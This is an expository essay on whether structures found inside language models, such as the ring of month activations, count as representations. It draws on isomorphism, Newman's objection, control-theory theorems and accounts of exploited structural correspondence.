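# When internal structure in a neural network counts as representation: usable models and mere isomorphism

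## Networks, activations and the question of what they represent

A neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers often find structure inside these networks that matches structure in the world, and they commonly call it a "representation" of whatever it matches.

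The standard example is the calendar. When researchers give a language model the names of the twelve months and plot the numbers it computes for each in a suitable way, the months fall roughly on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported the circle in OpenAI's GPT-2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found it in Google's Gemma 2 2B and traced it to how often month names occur together in text. All three models are small and openly available.

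What would make that circle the model's representation of the calendar, and not just a pattern that people can see in a plot? GPT-2 has the circle but can't do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave three models 144 questions of the form "Four months from January is". Meta's Llama 3 8B got 143 right, Mistral 7B got 125, and GPT-2 got 10, when random guessing would get about 12. GPT-2 may use the circle for something else, or for nothing.

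Part of the trouble is that machine-learning practitioners and philosophers use the word "representation" differently. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that practitioners often apply it to any pattern of activity that correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more than correlation. The pattern must carry information about the thing it represents, that information must guide what the system does next, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong.

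### Activations, layers and manifolds

A network consists of simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output, which the unit passes on, is called its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces at one moment, which is the more common sense below. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

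Current language models first cut a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then revises every token's list based on the other tokens. The word "May" starts out with the same list whether it names a month or opens a polite question, and later layers give the two uses different lists. Karkada and colleagues observed this in the pattern of the months, which became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

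Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and each produces a list of 2,304 numbers per token. Karkada and colleagues fed it the words "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and kept the lists for the last token. Each layer therefore yields twelve lists, one for each month. If each number in a list serves as a coordinate, the list is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, called the layer's activation space. Distance works there much as it does in a room, so similar lists are points close together.

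To visualize the space, researchers have to project it onto a few dimensions. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plot the points along a few of those directions. The month circle is one such plot, and researchers have some choice about which directions to show. Engels and colleagues mostly found their circles in the second and third directions, because the first tracked something like intensity, and they suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone.

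A manifold, in this literature, is a curve or curved surface in activation space, such as a circle, along which related activations lie. The word needs some care because researchers observe a handful of points and fit the curve through them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether any activations fall between the points for the days of the week, which also form a circle. They averaged the activations for each day over many prompts and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters, with none in the gaps between them. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

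Engels and colleagues had earlier taken such a shift ("very early on Monday" lands slightly towards Sunday) as a sign that the circle tracks continuous time. Gupta and colleagues also found the shift, but "very rainy" produced one of about the same size, so the shift is poor evidence about time. They tested weekdays, not months, but Engels and colleagues had themselves noted that the months sit at the corners of a twelve-sided figure with nothing between them. "The month circle" is therefore best understood as shorthand for twelve points in a ring.

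### Probes, interventions and circuits

A probe is a simple function that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Engels and colleagues built one for the month circle. They numbered the months α = 1 to 12, reduced each activation to its five leading principal components, and fitted a linear function to map these components as closely as possible to the point (cos 2πα/12, sin 2πα/12), which is the position of month α when the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle. If a probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use that information.

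In an intervention, a researcher changes activations while the network is running and records the effect on later processing or output. One common form, activation patching, replaces activations from one run with the corresponding activations from a run on a different input. In the case of the months, a researcher can move the point for April to where July belongs and see whether the answer to "four months from April" also moves by three months. Millière and Buckner describe a case in which researchers erased the information about whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model got worse at choosing the matching verb. An intervention can show that the activity it alters affects what the network does.

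In a circuit study, researchers try to find the components and connections that carry out a particular computation, called a circuit, and work out what each part contributes. The parts may be whole layers, single units or directions in activation space. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help to answer questions about months, and found that they add in base 10 instead of rotating around a circle of months. A good circuit study can show how the network gets from its input to its answer, which neither a probe nor a single intervention does.

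### Structural correspondence and isomorphism

It is still vague to say that the circle "matches" the calendar, and two terms help make the claim exact. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, if anything does. Here, each of the twelve points is a vehicle. The target is what a vehicle is said to represent, such as the month of March.

Take a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set of targets with a relation S among them. A structural correspondence is a function f that assigns a target to each vehicle so that, for any vehicles a and b,

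if S(f(a), f(b)), then R(a, b).

Whenever two targets stand in the relation S, in other words, their vehicles stand in the relation R. An isomorphism asks for more. The function f must pair the vehicles with the targets one to one, with none left over on either side, and the condition must run in both directions:

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

Suppose three towns, Westby, Midham and Eastley, lie in that order from west to east along a road, and a sheet of paper has three marks in a row. Let f assign the left mark to Westby, the middle one to Midham and the right one to Eastley. Let S be "is west of" and R be "is to the left of". Whenever one town is west of another, its mark is to the left of the other's mark, and the reverse is also true. The marks and the towns are therefore isomorphic with respect to these relations. If we add a fourth mark just beside the middle one and assign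 it to Midham too, the first condition still holds. There is still a structural correspondence, but it is no longer an isomorphism because two marks share a town.

The relations R and S can be of different kinds. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, stresses that a correspondence preserves a pattern of relations and need not copy the relations themselves. In the month circle, S can be "is next to in the calendar" and R "is next to on the ring", so closeness in activation space stands in for closeness in time.

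The choice of relations also matters. The three marks preserve the order of the towns, but they do not preserve the distances unless someone spaced them carefully. The one-way condition is especially easy to satisfy. If R is "is on the same sheet of paper as", it holds between every pair of marks, so the condition is met automatically. Some definitions require more than relations. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* quotes a 1990 definition by the psychologist C. R. Gallistel that also requires the mapping to cover operations, meaning things that one can do with the entities on each side.

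### Three things a match might amount to

*Mere isomorphism* is an exact or approximate structural correspondence, with no claim that the system uses it. The name is slightly loose, since the matches in real networks are never perfect. The three marks on the paper would still correspond to the towns if they were drips of coffee.

Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams distinguishes two further conditions that an *exploited correspondence* meets. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing responds to the relations among the vehicles, not just to each vehicle separately. A traveller who treats each mark as a separate reminder (first mark, bring an umbrella) fails this condition because he responds to the marks but not to their order. The second is success relevance, which means that how well the system does its task depends on how well the internal structure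 matches the target. A traveller who steers by the order of the marks meets both conditions, since marks in the wrong order would lead him to the wrong town.

Many philosophers distinguish representations from mere patterns roughly by whether the system uses a correspondence to perform its tasks. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that structural representations are a distinctive kind because the system exploits a correspondence to accomplish some task. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that a system's states have content if a correspondence explains, in the right way, how the system performs its tasks.

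A *manipulable model* is an exploited structure that the system can also transform, or run independently of its current input, to answer questions about its target. The traveller can trace the marks from first to last at home and work out that the road to Eastley goes through Midham. A network with a manipulable model of the calendar might take the point for January, rotate it four steps around the ring and arrive at the point for May, even though May did not appear in the prompt.

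### What depends on the answer

Structure that the network does not use cannot explain what the network does. If erasing the circle would leave every output unchanged, the circle does not help cause those outputs, however well it matches the calendar. This matters in practice to anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour, or to edit or monitor the network.

Feucht and colleagues found that, on questions about months spanning a year or less, Llama-3.1-8B made most of its mistakes where the answer had to pass the end of the cycle. Someone who saw the model's month circle and assumed that the model counts around it would not have predicted this. Because a circle has no end, they would have expected the step from December to January to be as easy as any other.

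Editing can go wrong in a similar way, because the more striking structure may be the wrong one to edit for a given purpose. If the model represents weekdays as a continuous circle, moving the activation for Wednesday part of the way towards Thursday should make the predicted hour later. Gupta and colleagues tried this with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the model's predicted hour hardly changed. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction off the circle, which they took from the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

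A probe used for monitoring may still predict behaviour reasonably well even if it reads structure the network doesn't use, as long as the structure and the behaviour share a cause and keep varying together. But the output can then change while the probe's reading stays the same. Such a monitor can be trusted only on inputs like those it was tested on, and its readings may stop tracking the behaviour after further training.

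## Mere isomorphism: why a structural match is not enough

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. When we hear notes of different pitch, he thought, we can infer that their causes form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves. The mathematician Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if this were all we knew, we would know almost nothing. His argument was about physics and perception, but it applies to any bare claim that two things share a structure, such as the claim that twelve points in a network share the structure of the calendar.

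### A structure for any dozen objects

Newman says two systems have the same structure when they are isomorphic in the sense defined above. His example is a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair among the four know each other, the map is a ring. The people need not stand in a circle or resemble dots for the map to share their structure.

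His argument against Russell has four steps:

1. If we know only the structure of the world, all we can claim is that there is some relation R under which the things in the world have a certain structure W. We can't add which relation R is, because that would be knowledge of something besides structure.
2. On Russell's own definition, a relation is nothing more than the class of pairs that it holds between. Any list of pairs will do.
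3. For any collection with the right number of members, we can therefore write down a relation that gives it the structure W.
4. So the claim that some such relation exists amounts to a claim about how many things there are.

The third step is easy to carry out. We can draw W as dots and lines, pair each dot with a different member of the collection in any order, and let R hold between two members exactly when a line joins their dots. If we take twelve coins from a jar, name them January to December in whatever order they come out, and let R hold between coins named after neighbouring months, the coins are isomorphic to the calendar. The same procedure works for any other twelve objects.

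Someone studying a network can easily make an equally empty claim. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a linear function (with a constant added) can almost always send twelve points in it to any twelve positions on a plane. One such function would put the months in a ring in calendar order, and another would put them in alphabetical order, even in an untrained network. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their probe on only five principal components. The linear function then has at most six adjustable numbers per coordinate with which to place twelve points, so it can fail. Causal abstraction, which relates a network to a simpler algorithm, has a similar problem when researchers put no limits on the map between the two.

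### Fixing the relation in advance

The main reply to Newman is that R has to be a real relation, fixed before anyone looks for the match. Newman partly agreed. He wrote that the only important statements about structure concern the structure set up by "a given, definite, relation". But he denied that Russell could rescue his theory just by insisting that R be "real" and not "fictitious", where a fictitious relation has no property except that it holds between the pairs on its list. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and want a relation that holds between a and each of the others but between no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is trivial but not fictitious. Russell would then have to say that R is important, and Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance when we know only which things they relate.

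His point also applies to neural networks. Suppose we count two of the twelve activations as related if they come from the names of neighbouring months. That relation is real, and it matches the calendar perfectly in any network, trained or not. So the relation has to be one that we can calculate from the activations alone, such as distance in activation space. Researchers are much better placed than Russell was, because they can record the activations and measure the distances, whereas Russell's relations held among events that nobody perceives.

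*The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) recounts that Russell acknowledged the force of the objection in a letter and proposed a relation that we can perceive directly, while Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis appealed to "natural" relations. Isaac argues that a claim of isomorphism only makes sense relative to relations we have already accepted as candidates, and that we should accept the claim only if the match holds for some reason, such as a mechanism that produces it. This answer does not give any relation a special place in nature. To see why candidates are needed, consider the whole numbers and the fractions. We can pair them one to one, but not in a way that preserves their usual order, because between any two fractions there is another. We could define a new order on the fractions that does match, but that would not answer the original question about their usual order.

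Once we fix the relation, a match is hard to get by accident. Suppose twelve points lie on a ring, and R holds between neighbouring points. There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to assign the twelve months to the points. Only 24 of these put neighbouring months on neighbouring points, because January can go on any of the twelve points and the year can then run in either direction. A random assignment would succeed about once in 20 million attempts.

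A correct order is much more impressive when there are more points. The chance that n points fall on a ring in the right order by luck is 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 360 for the seven days of the week and 1 in 3 for Newman's four acquaintances. Researchers also have some freedom to choose what they plot, which raises the odds of a lucky match. If they look at every pair among the first five principal components, they search ten planes. For the months, the chance that at least one of those planes shows the right order by luck is still no more than about 1 in 2 million.

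The month circle is almost certainly not a fluke, but we can explain it without assuming that the network uses it. Karkada and colleagues explain it by the statistics of text, and their explanation does not depend on what later layers do with the circle. It would also satisfy Isaac's demand for a mechanism. Fixing the relation in advance answers the charge that the match is trivial, but does not show whether the network uses the circle.

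### One structure, many targets

A ring of twelve points matches the months of the year, but also the hours on a clock face, the signs of the zodiac and the notes of the chromatic scale. If isomorphism were enough for representation, the points would represent all of these at once. Fixing the relations in advance doesn't help much, because "next to on the clock face" is as legitimate a relation as "next to in the calendar".

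The same problem arises within a single target. The 24 ways of assigning points to months that preserve the order of neighbours are all equally good isomorphisms, and under one of them the point that the network produces from "March" stands for September. Richer relations can narrow the choice. If the points for the summer months lay closer together than those for the winter months, and some measurable property of the months had the same uneven spacing, most of the 24 would no longer fit. But the points would still be isomorphic to anything else with that spacing.

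An obvious and sensible remedy is to say that the point stands for March because the word "March" produces it, but this causal link isn't part of the isomorphism. The link also leaves open whether the point stands for the month or the word, since the names of the months form the same ring as the months.

A further objection is that isomorphism is symmetric and representation is not. If a function pairs the points with the months and preserves the relations in both directions, so does its inverse. If isomorphism were enough for representation, the calendar would represent the inside of Gemma 2 2B just as much as the inside of Gemma 2 2B represents the calendar. Everything would also represent itself, since everything is isomorphic to itself.

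Requiring only a one-way structural correspondence does not settle which of two things represents the other, because such correspondences can still run in both directions. The earlier sheet of paper had four marks for three towns, two of them for Midham. We can also assign one mark to each town, leaving out Midham's spare. Whenever one of these marks is to the left of another, its town is west of the other's town, so the towns also correspond structurally to the marks. The paper is a map of the road because travellers use it to find the towns, whereas nobody walks along the road to find out what is on the paper.

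### Theorems that call a mapping a model

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani reports that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists cite two theorems as proof or strong evidence that a good controller needs an internal model of what it controls. If the theorems did prove this, we could infer that a network contains a model from its good performance alone. Thobani objects that both theorems define "model" as a kind of mapping, and that the definitions count far too many things as models.

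One of them is the Good Regulator Theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator and a system whose events, R and S, jointly determine an outcome Z. At an airport, R might be what happens in the control tower, S the positions of the aircraft and the fuel they have left, and Z how the landings turn out. Regulation is optimal, on their definition, when it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by the entropy

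H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when one outcome is certain and larger when the outcomes vary more. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is one whose events are a function of the system's events, h: S → R.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event s in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All its responses to s must therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator can then use just one response to each s without changing the entropy, and such a rule is a function from S to R.

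In their abstract, Conant and Ashby describe such a regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, but the mapping h need not be one to one or preserve any relation. They acknowledge that, with so many definitions of isomorphism available, one might seem able to make almost any claim true by adjusting the definition, but they thought their own case was worth singling out.

Thobani's counterexample uses a golf putter. The golfer can hold the putter at any angle R from 60 to 120 degrees, S is where the hole is, and Z is whether the ball drops in. The ground slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle. The entropy of the outcome is therefore always zero, so every regulator is optimal, and the simplest is a putter fixed at an arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, so the theorem's definition makes this putter a model of where the hole is, even though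 the angle would be 63 degrees wherever the hole was.

Control theorists have proved more demanding results since the 1970s, under the name of the Internal Model Principle. Thobani examines a 2018 version by W. M. Wonham. It concerns a controller, a "plant" that the controller is supposed to keep in a good state, and an "exosystem" that disturbs the plant. With an autopilot, for instance, the plant is the aircraft and the exosystem is the wind. Wonham assumes that:

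- the controller eventually keeps the plant in a good state;
- the states of the controller and the plant are functions of the exosystem's state;
- the full sequence of controller states would reveal how the exosystem started;
- the controller receives a signal from outside only when something is wrong.

He concludes that the controller contains an internal model, which means that it meets two criteria:

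- **Controller autonomy:** the controller's next state depends only on its current state, so C(t + 1) = g(C(t)) for some function g.
- **Injective mapping:** the controller's state is a function of the exosystem's state, C = f(E), and f never gives the same controller state for two different exosystem states.

When both hold, the controller goes through its states in step with the exosystem, and each exosystem state corresponds to a different controller state. This is an isomorphism between two processes. The putter doesn't qualify, because its one angle corresponds to every possible location of the hole.

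A bicycle's suspension spring does qualify. In Thobani's example, the exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, described by its height H and the change ΔH from this moment to the next. The spring is the controller, described by its length and the change in its length, and the frame is the plant. Thobani stipulates that each change in height is half the previous one until it falls below 0.1, and that the ground is level after that. If the ground starts at height 0 with a change of 0.4, its height runs 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and then stays at 0.75. Higher ground compresses the spring more, so each height has its own spring length, and the mapping is injective. Autonomy follows because the spring's current state fixes the ground's current state, which fixes the ground's next state, which fixes the spring's next state.

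Thobani gives two reasons why the spring is still not a model of the ground. First, nothing uses the match to predict the ground's height or to work out how long the spring should be, and the match is just a by-product of the ground pushing on the spring. Second, the spring can't run offline. If we lift the wheel off the ground, the spring can't go through the heights that would have come next.

In Thobani's version of the bicycle, the frame is steady exactly when the ground is level, so the spring contributes nothing. In a real bicycle, the spring steadies the frame by shortening as the ground rises, so one could argue that the match does help keep the frame steady. The point about running offline holds in both cases.

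A defender of the Internal Model Principle could accept that point and require that the exosystem no longer affect the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. At the start, either a high wave throws the rock up the beach or a low wave drags it down to the seabed, and it stays there for good. The rock also emits radiation in a pattern that puts it in a different state at every moment, so it contains a clock. Together, the clock and the rock's location determine whether the current wave is high or low, even though the waves no longer affect the rock. If we sort the rock's states by whether they coincide with a high or a low wave, the wave heights map one to one onto the two groups, and the groups alternate as the waves do.

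The rock meets the stricter criteria only because we used the waves to define the groups, which is the same trick we used with the coins. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar trick in 1988 to argue that every physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Isaac objects that Putnam stipulated the states he needed, whereas a claim of isomorphism should be about structure that we can discover. This objection applies to the rock but not to the spring, because anyone can measure the spring's length without looking at the ground.

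According to Thobani, both definitions lack prediction by an agent. In a genuine model, an agent uses the model's variables to predict variables in the target, and must be able to exploit the mapping between them to succeed at some task. Thobani also considers requiring that a model can run without outside influence, but suspects that complete independence is too much to ask. This account is a first suggestion, and it does not spell out what "exploit" means. Shea's conditions of causal sensitivity and success relevance are meant to do that.

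### What an observer can extract

A newer theorem uses a much stricter definition of a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as estimates of the probability that the environment moves from one state to another when an agent takes a given action. Anyone who has these estimates for every state and action can simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues reject the Good Regulator Theorem for much the same reason as Thobani, because under it a policy that always takes the same action would count as a model.

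A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history and each goal. The goals in the theorem are sequences of up to n sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, the probabilities don't change over time, and the agent always sees the current state. Suppose that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. An observer can then work out each P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

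√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.075 when n = 101 and by at most 0.024 when n = 1,001.

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. For example, suppose a robot opens a stiff door with probability 0.7 on each attempt. We give it a choice between two goals: press button A and then open the door at most k times in the next ten attempts, or press button B and then open it more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button for the likelier goal. When k is 6, the chance of at most k successes is about 0.35, so the robot presses B. When k is 7, the chance is about 0.62, so it presses A. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten. We need only the robot's first action for each k, so we can do this without examining its internals.

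Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error. Richens and colleagues also proved that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. So the theorem, unlike the Good Regulator Theorem, doesn't imply that every successful agent contains a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

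Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model that the observer extracts. Their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model but, they write, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They add that they set out to recover the true probabilities, not whatever model the agent relies on to choose its actions.

The match matters to the agent's success, because an agent whose choices implied badly wrong probabilities would fail at some of the goals. But the match is between the agent's choices and the environment, and it does not have to involve any internal structure that corresponds to the environment. The observer asks the questions, notes where the answers switch and divides by the number of attempts, so the figure of 0.7 may first appear in the observer's notes. An agent that stored its answer to every bet in a table would yield the same figure without ever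 calculating how likely the door was to open or simulating an attempt.

One can reply that no real agent could be such a table. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so a network that handled all of them would need some shortcut, such as the natural one of working with estimated probabilities. I think this is a good reason to expect a model in a very general agent, but this argument about efficiency goes beyond the theorem. The proof relies on competence at only n of these goals, and a table for so few could be quite short.

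Cifuentes also points out that the agent may do little with what it knows. In the proof for environments that the agent can't fully observe, an optimal policy chooses its first action according to which goal is more likely and then moves at random. This works even if every state looks the same to the agent, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The method always extracts the same world model from two agents with the same policy, even if one plans with transition probabilities and the other looks up its answers.

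## Exploited correspondence: what it means for a system to use a structure

Cognitive scientists often call a state a representation just because it responds to something outside the system and has effects inside it. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, objects that this usage would make every theory of the mind representational, since every mechanism has inner states of that kind. In what he calls the job description challenge, he asks anyone who uses the word to explain, in physical or computational terms, what the state does that makes it a representation.

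He compares this to calling an organ a pump. If a biologist can explain how the organ pumps only by saying that it absorbs a chemical, we should conclude that it is a sponge. The organ may still be vital to the animal, and the biologist may be wrong only in calling it a pump. A state in a neural network can likewise affect the output by passing a signal along, without doing anything we would recognise as representing.

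Explaining where a state gets its content does not meet the challenge. A compass needle carries information about north because the Earth's magnetism turns it. Someone could understand that without knowing that people use the needle to find their way, which is the job that makes it a representation. The compass has a person to read it, but a theory of the mind can't explain thought by putting a smaller thinker inside the head. If we leave out the reader and say only that the needle has effects, we have described a mechanism like any other. Ramsey thinks that theories of the mind as a symbol-processing computer can avoid this difficulty, and that most of the newer theories, including those based on neural networks, can't.

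### Success that depends on the match

A mechanism can follow a map without understanding it. A familiar example is a toy car steered by a pin that runs along a groove in a card. If the groove has the same bends as the track, the car stays on the track. Nobody reads the card, but the car succeeds because the groove matches the track, and it would crash with a card for a different track.

O'Brien and Opie (2004), Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) and Shea all hold that a structural correspondence makes something a representation, or gives it its content, when the system succeeds because of the correspondence. O'Brien and Opie look for the structure in the whole space of a network's possible states. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the correspondence causes success, in the sense that changing how close the correspondence is would change how well the system does. Shea also requires causal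 sensitivity.

Artiga's formal statement of Shea's account links causal sensitivity to success relevance. Some component of the system must respond to R, the relation among the vehicles. That sensitivity and the correspondence between R and S, the relation among the targets, must together explain how the system performs its task.

Causal sensitivity depends only on what happens inside the system, so we could check it without knowing what the vehicles stand for. Success relevance also depends on the target. The toy car meets both conditions. Its pin responds to the bends in the groove, and the car stays on the track because those bends match the track's.

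Artiga also adopts a test from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and from Shea. If the system succeeds more often when we strengthen the match between R and S, and less often when we weaken it, we have some evidence that the system exploits the match. Each vehicle must stay paired with its own target during the test, or a failure might show only that the system has mixed up its targets. This is hard to ensure in an activation space, because changing the distance between two points requires moving at least one of them, and a later layer may then no longer process the moved point as the same vehicle.

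### Hues, asteroids and routes through a maze

Suppose some neurons in an animal's brain differ slightly in hue. By chance, their order from yellow to red matches the order of the trees in its territory from sour fruit to sweet. The match is perfect, and it concerns something the animal cares about. But no neuron responds to the colour of another, so we could dye them all grey and the animal would choose the same trees. The hues fail the condition of causal sensitivity, so they can't help explain the animal's success.

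The visual cortex may be a real case. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, so the cells form a map of what the animal sees. Artiga describes the hypothesis that this layout merely saves energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If that is right, we could move some of the cells without changing their connections, and the animal would see just as well. The units in an artificial network are a clearer case. If we shuffle the units of a layer and move their weights with them, the network's output stays the same, so any pattern in how the units are numbered has no effect on the output.

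Suppose a frog's brain has a separate state for each of three flies, and the distances between these states are proportional to the distances between the flies. By coincidence, they are also proportional to the distances between three asteroids. The frog strikes first at one of the two flies that are closest together, so that it can quickly catch the other, and it picks them out by comparing the distances between the states. Its brain is causally sensitive to these distances, since changing them would make it strike elsewhere. But the frog exploits only the correspondence with the flies, because it would catch fewer flies if that correspondence failed and just as many if the asteroids drifted apart.

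Success relevance therefore helps when one structure matches many targets. If a network uses a ring of points to answer questions about months, the ring's match with the months explains the network's right answers, while its equally good match with the signs of the zodiac does not. But the condition is only as precise as our description of the task. Researchers who study real frogs still disagree about whether the state that triggers a strike stands for food or for small moving objects, because the two usually occur together in a pond. For language models, Williams also considers whether the task concerns the world or only text.

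A system can also depend on a match without having a component that responds to it. Bees learn to extend the proboscis, a tongue-like organ, when they meet a colour or smell that has come with sugar. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. The local bees learn to associate pink with nectar, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with it. When the paint disappears, the garden bees can no longer find food reliably, because the connection in their brains does not match a lasting link in the world. Their success depends on the match, but Artiga thinks that bees probably fail the condition of causal sensitivity, because meeting it would require a further mechanism whose response varied with the strength of the connection.

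One might object that the strength of the connection affects whether the proboscis comes out, and that this is enough to count as sensitivity. There is no sharp line between a relation that transmits a signal and one that something else responds to. The same question arises for neural networks, because training stores a lot of structure in the weights, which shape the activations even though no layer takes them as input.

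The usual example of a structure that meets both conditions is found in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing place cells, each of which tends to fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. The relation R is the tendency of cells to activate each other, which is stronger between cells that stand for nearby places. R is not physical distance, because cells that sit side by side are no more likely than any other two to stand for places that are close together. Before a rat sets off along a path, the cells for places on it sometimes fire in the order the rat will pass them. Following Shea, Artiga supposes that the rat compares such sequences and takes the route with the shortest one.

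If the rat uses these cells to compare routes, its choice depends on the relations among the cells and on how well those relations match the maze. A rat whose cells linked distant places would choose longer routes. The recordings show the order in which the cells fire, but that the rat compares routes is an assumption, and both dependencies hold only if it is true. The rat would also be working out a route before taking it, but this off-line use is separate from exploiting a correspondence.

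### Whether detectors qualify

A detector is a mechanism that goes into a particular state when a particular thing is present. Ramsey and others hoped that structural representations would differ in kind from detectors. If a thermostat also counted as having structural representations, they would not have explained what is special about minds. Morgan (2014) replied that detectors are structural representations, and Nirshberg and Shapiro argued that the two differ only in degree.

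Artiga reconstructs their case with a cricket that can hear the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose a cell in its hearing organ fires 50 times as fast when there is ultrasound as when there is not. Ultrasound also has a far higher frequency than the usual background noise. The relation between the two firing rates therefore corresponds to a relation between the two kinds of sound, and the cricket escapes because each rate occurs at the right time. The cricket seems to be using a structural correspondence.

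Artiga answers with the strengthening and weakening test. If we made the cell fire 100 times as fast when on, but still only when there was ultrasound, the cricket would escape just as often. The cricket relies on each state separately and doesn't use the ratio between them. He makes much the same point about a photoreceptor, a cell in the eye whose firing rate varies with the light. We could explain its success with a list that pairs each firing rate with a light level and an effect, and we could reassign the rates as long as each still had its own light level. A network could likewise answer all 144 month questions from a list, and the order of its points around a ring would then contribute nothing.

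This reply is convincing for the cricket but less so for the photoreceptor, because it depends on how the next cell uses the photoreceptor's output. If the next cell fires faster when the photoreceptor does, reassigning the rates would scramble its response, so the order of the rates matters. That cell would also respond appropriately to a new light level, for which a list has no entry. To tell whether a graded detector exploits a correspondence, we therefore have to examine later processing as well as the detector.

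Artiga thinks that the two sides are partly talking past each other, because they mean different things by "using" a structure. He distinguishes five accounts, each stricter than the one before, and gives a mechanism that satisfies each:

| What the account requires | A mechanism that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system uses each vehicle | The cricket's on–off cell |
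| It also explains how the system uses relations among the vehicles | The bee's learned association |
| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in step to mark two features, such as yellow and round, as belonging to one object |
| The system performs varied mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect that compares its current view with a remembered view of a feeding place |
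| The system can also use the structure off-line | The rat's place cells |

Of the five accounts, only Shea's requires a component to respond to the relations, and it excludes the cricket's cell. Artiga doubts that any of the five supports the structuralist claim that exploiting a correspondence makes a structure a representation. As the requirements become stricter, the added features seem to explain more of why a system counts as representing. Crickets and rats both rely on a correspondence, so if only the rat is a clear case of representation, the reason is probably something else, such as its ability to consider a route it is not on. The features also don't always occur together. Even a detector can work off-line, as a body clock does when it keeps time for days without daylight. A concept that combines these features may not pick out any natural kind.

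This is a good argument against treating structural representation as a single thing, but a weaker one against the individual conditions, which we can test one at a time. If anything, it is a reason to distinguish causal sensitivity, success relevance and off-line use, and to report which of them an experiment has established.

Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, finds a different ambiguity, in what has the structure. He distinguishes four things that philosophers call structural representations:

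- A *structural map* is a single vehicle whose parts correspond to the parts of its target, as with a map of Europe.
- A *structural simulation* is a computation whose steps correspond to changes in the target. A shop's computer that subtracts sales from stock simulates the stockroom.
- A *structural space* is the whole range of states that a graded detector can be in. The possible heights of a thermometer's column preserve the order of the temperatures.
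- In *structural dynamics*, the changes in a detector over time correspond to changes in the target. The sensor on a garage door switches on and off as cars come and go.

On this classification, every detector is a case of structural dynamics and every graded detector has a structural space, but detectors are neither maps nor simulations. Facchin argued in 2021 that detectors met the main conditions for being maps, but he now says he was wrong. He thinks the debate changed its subject at least twice, as each side answered a claim about one of these four categories with a claim about another.

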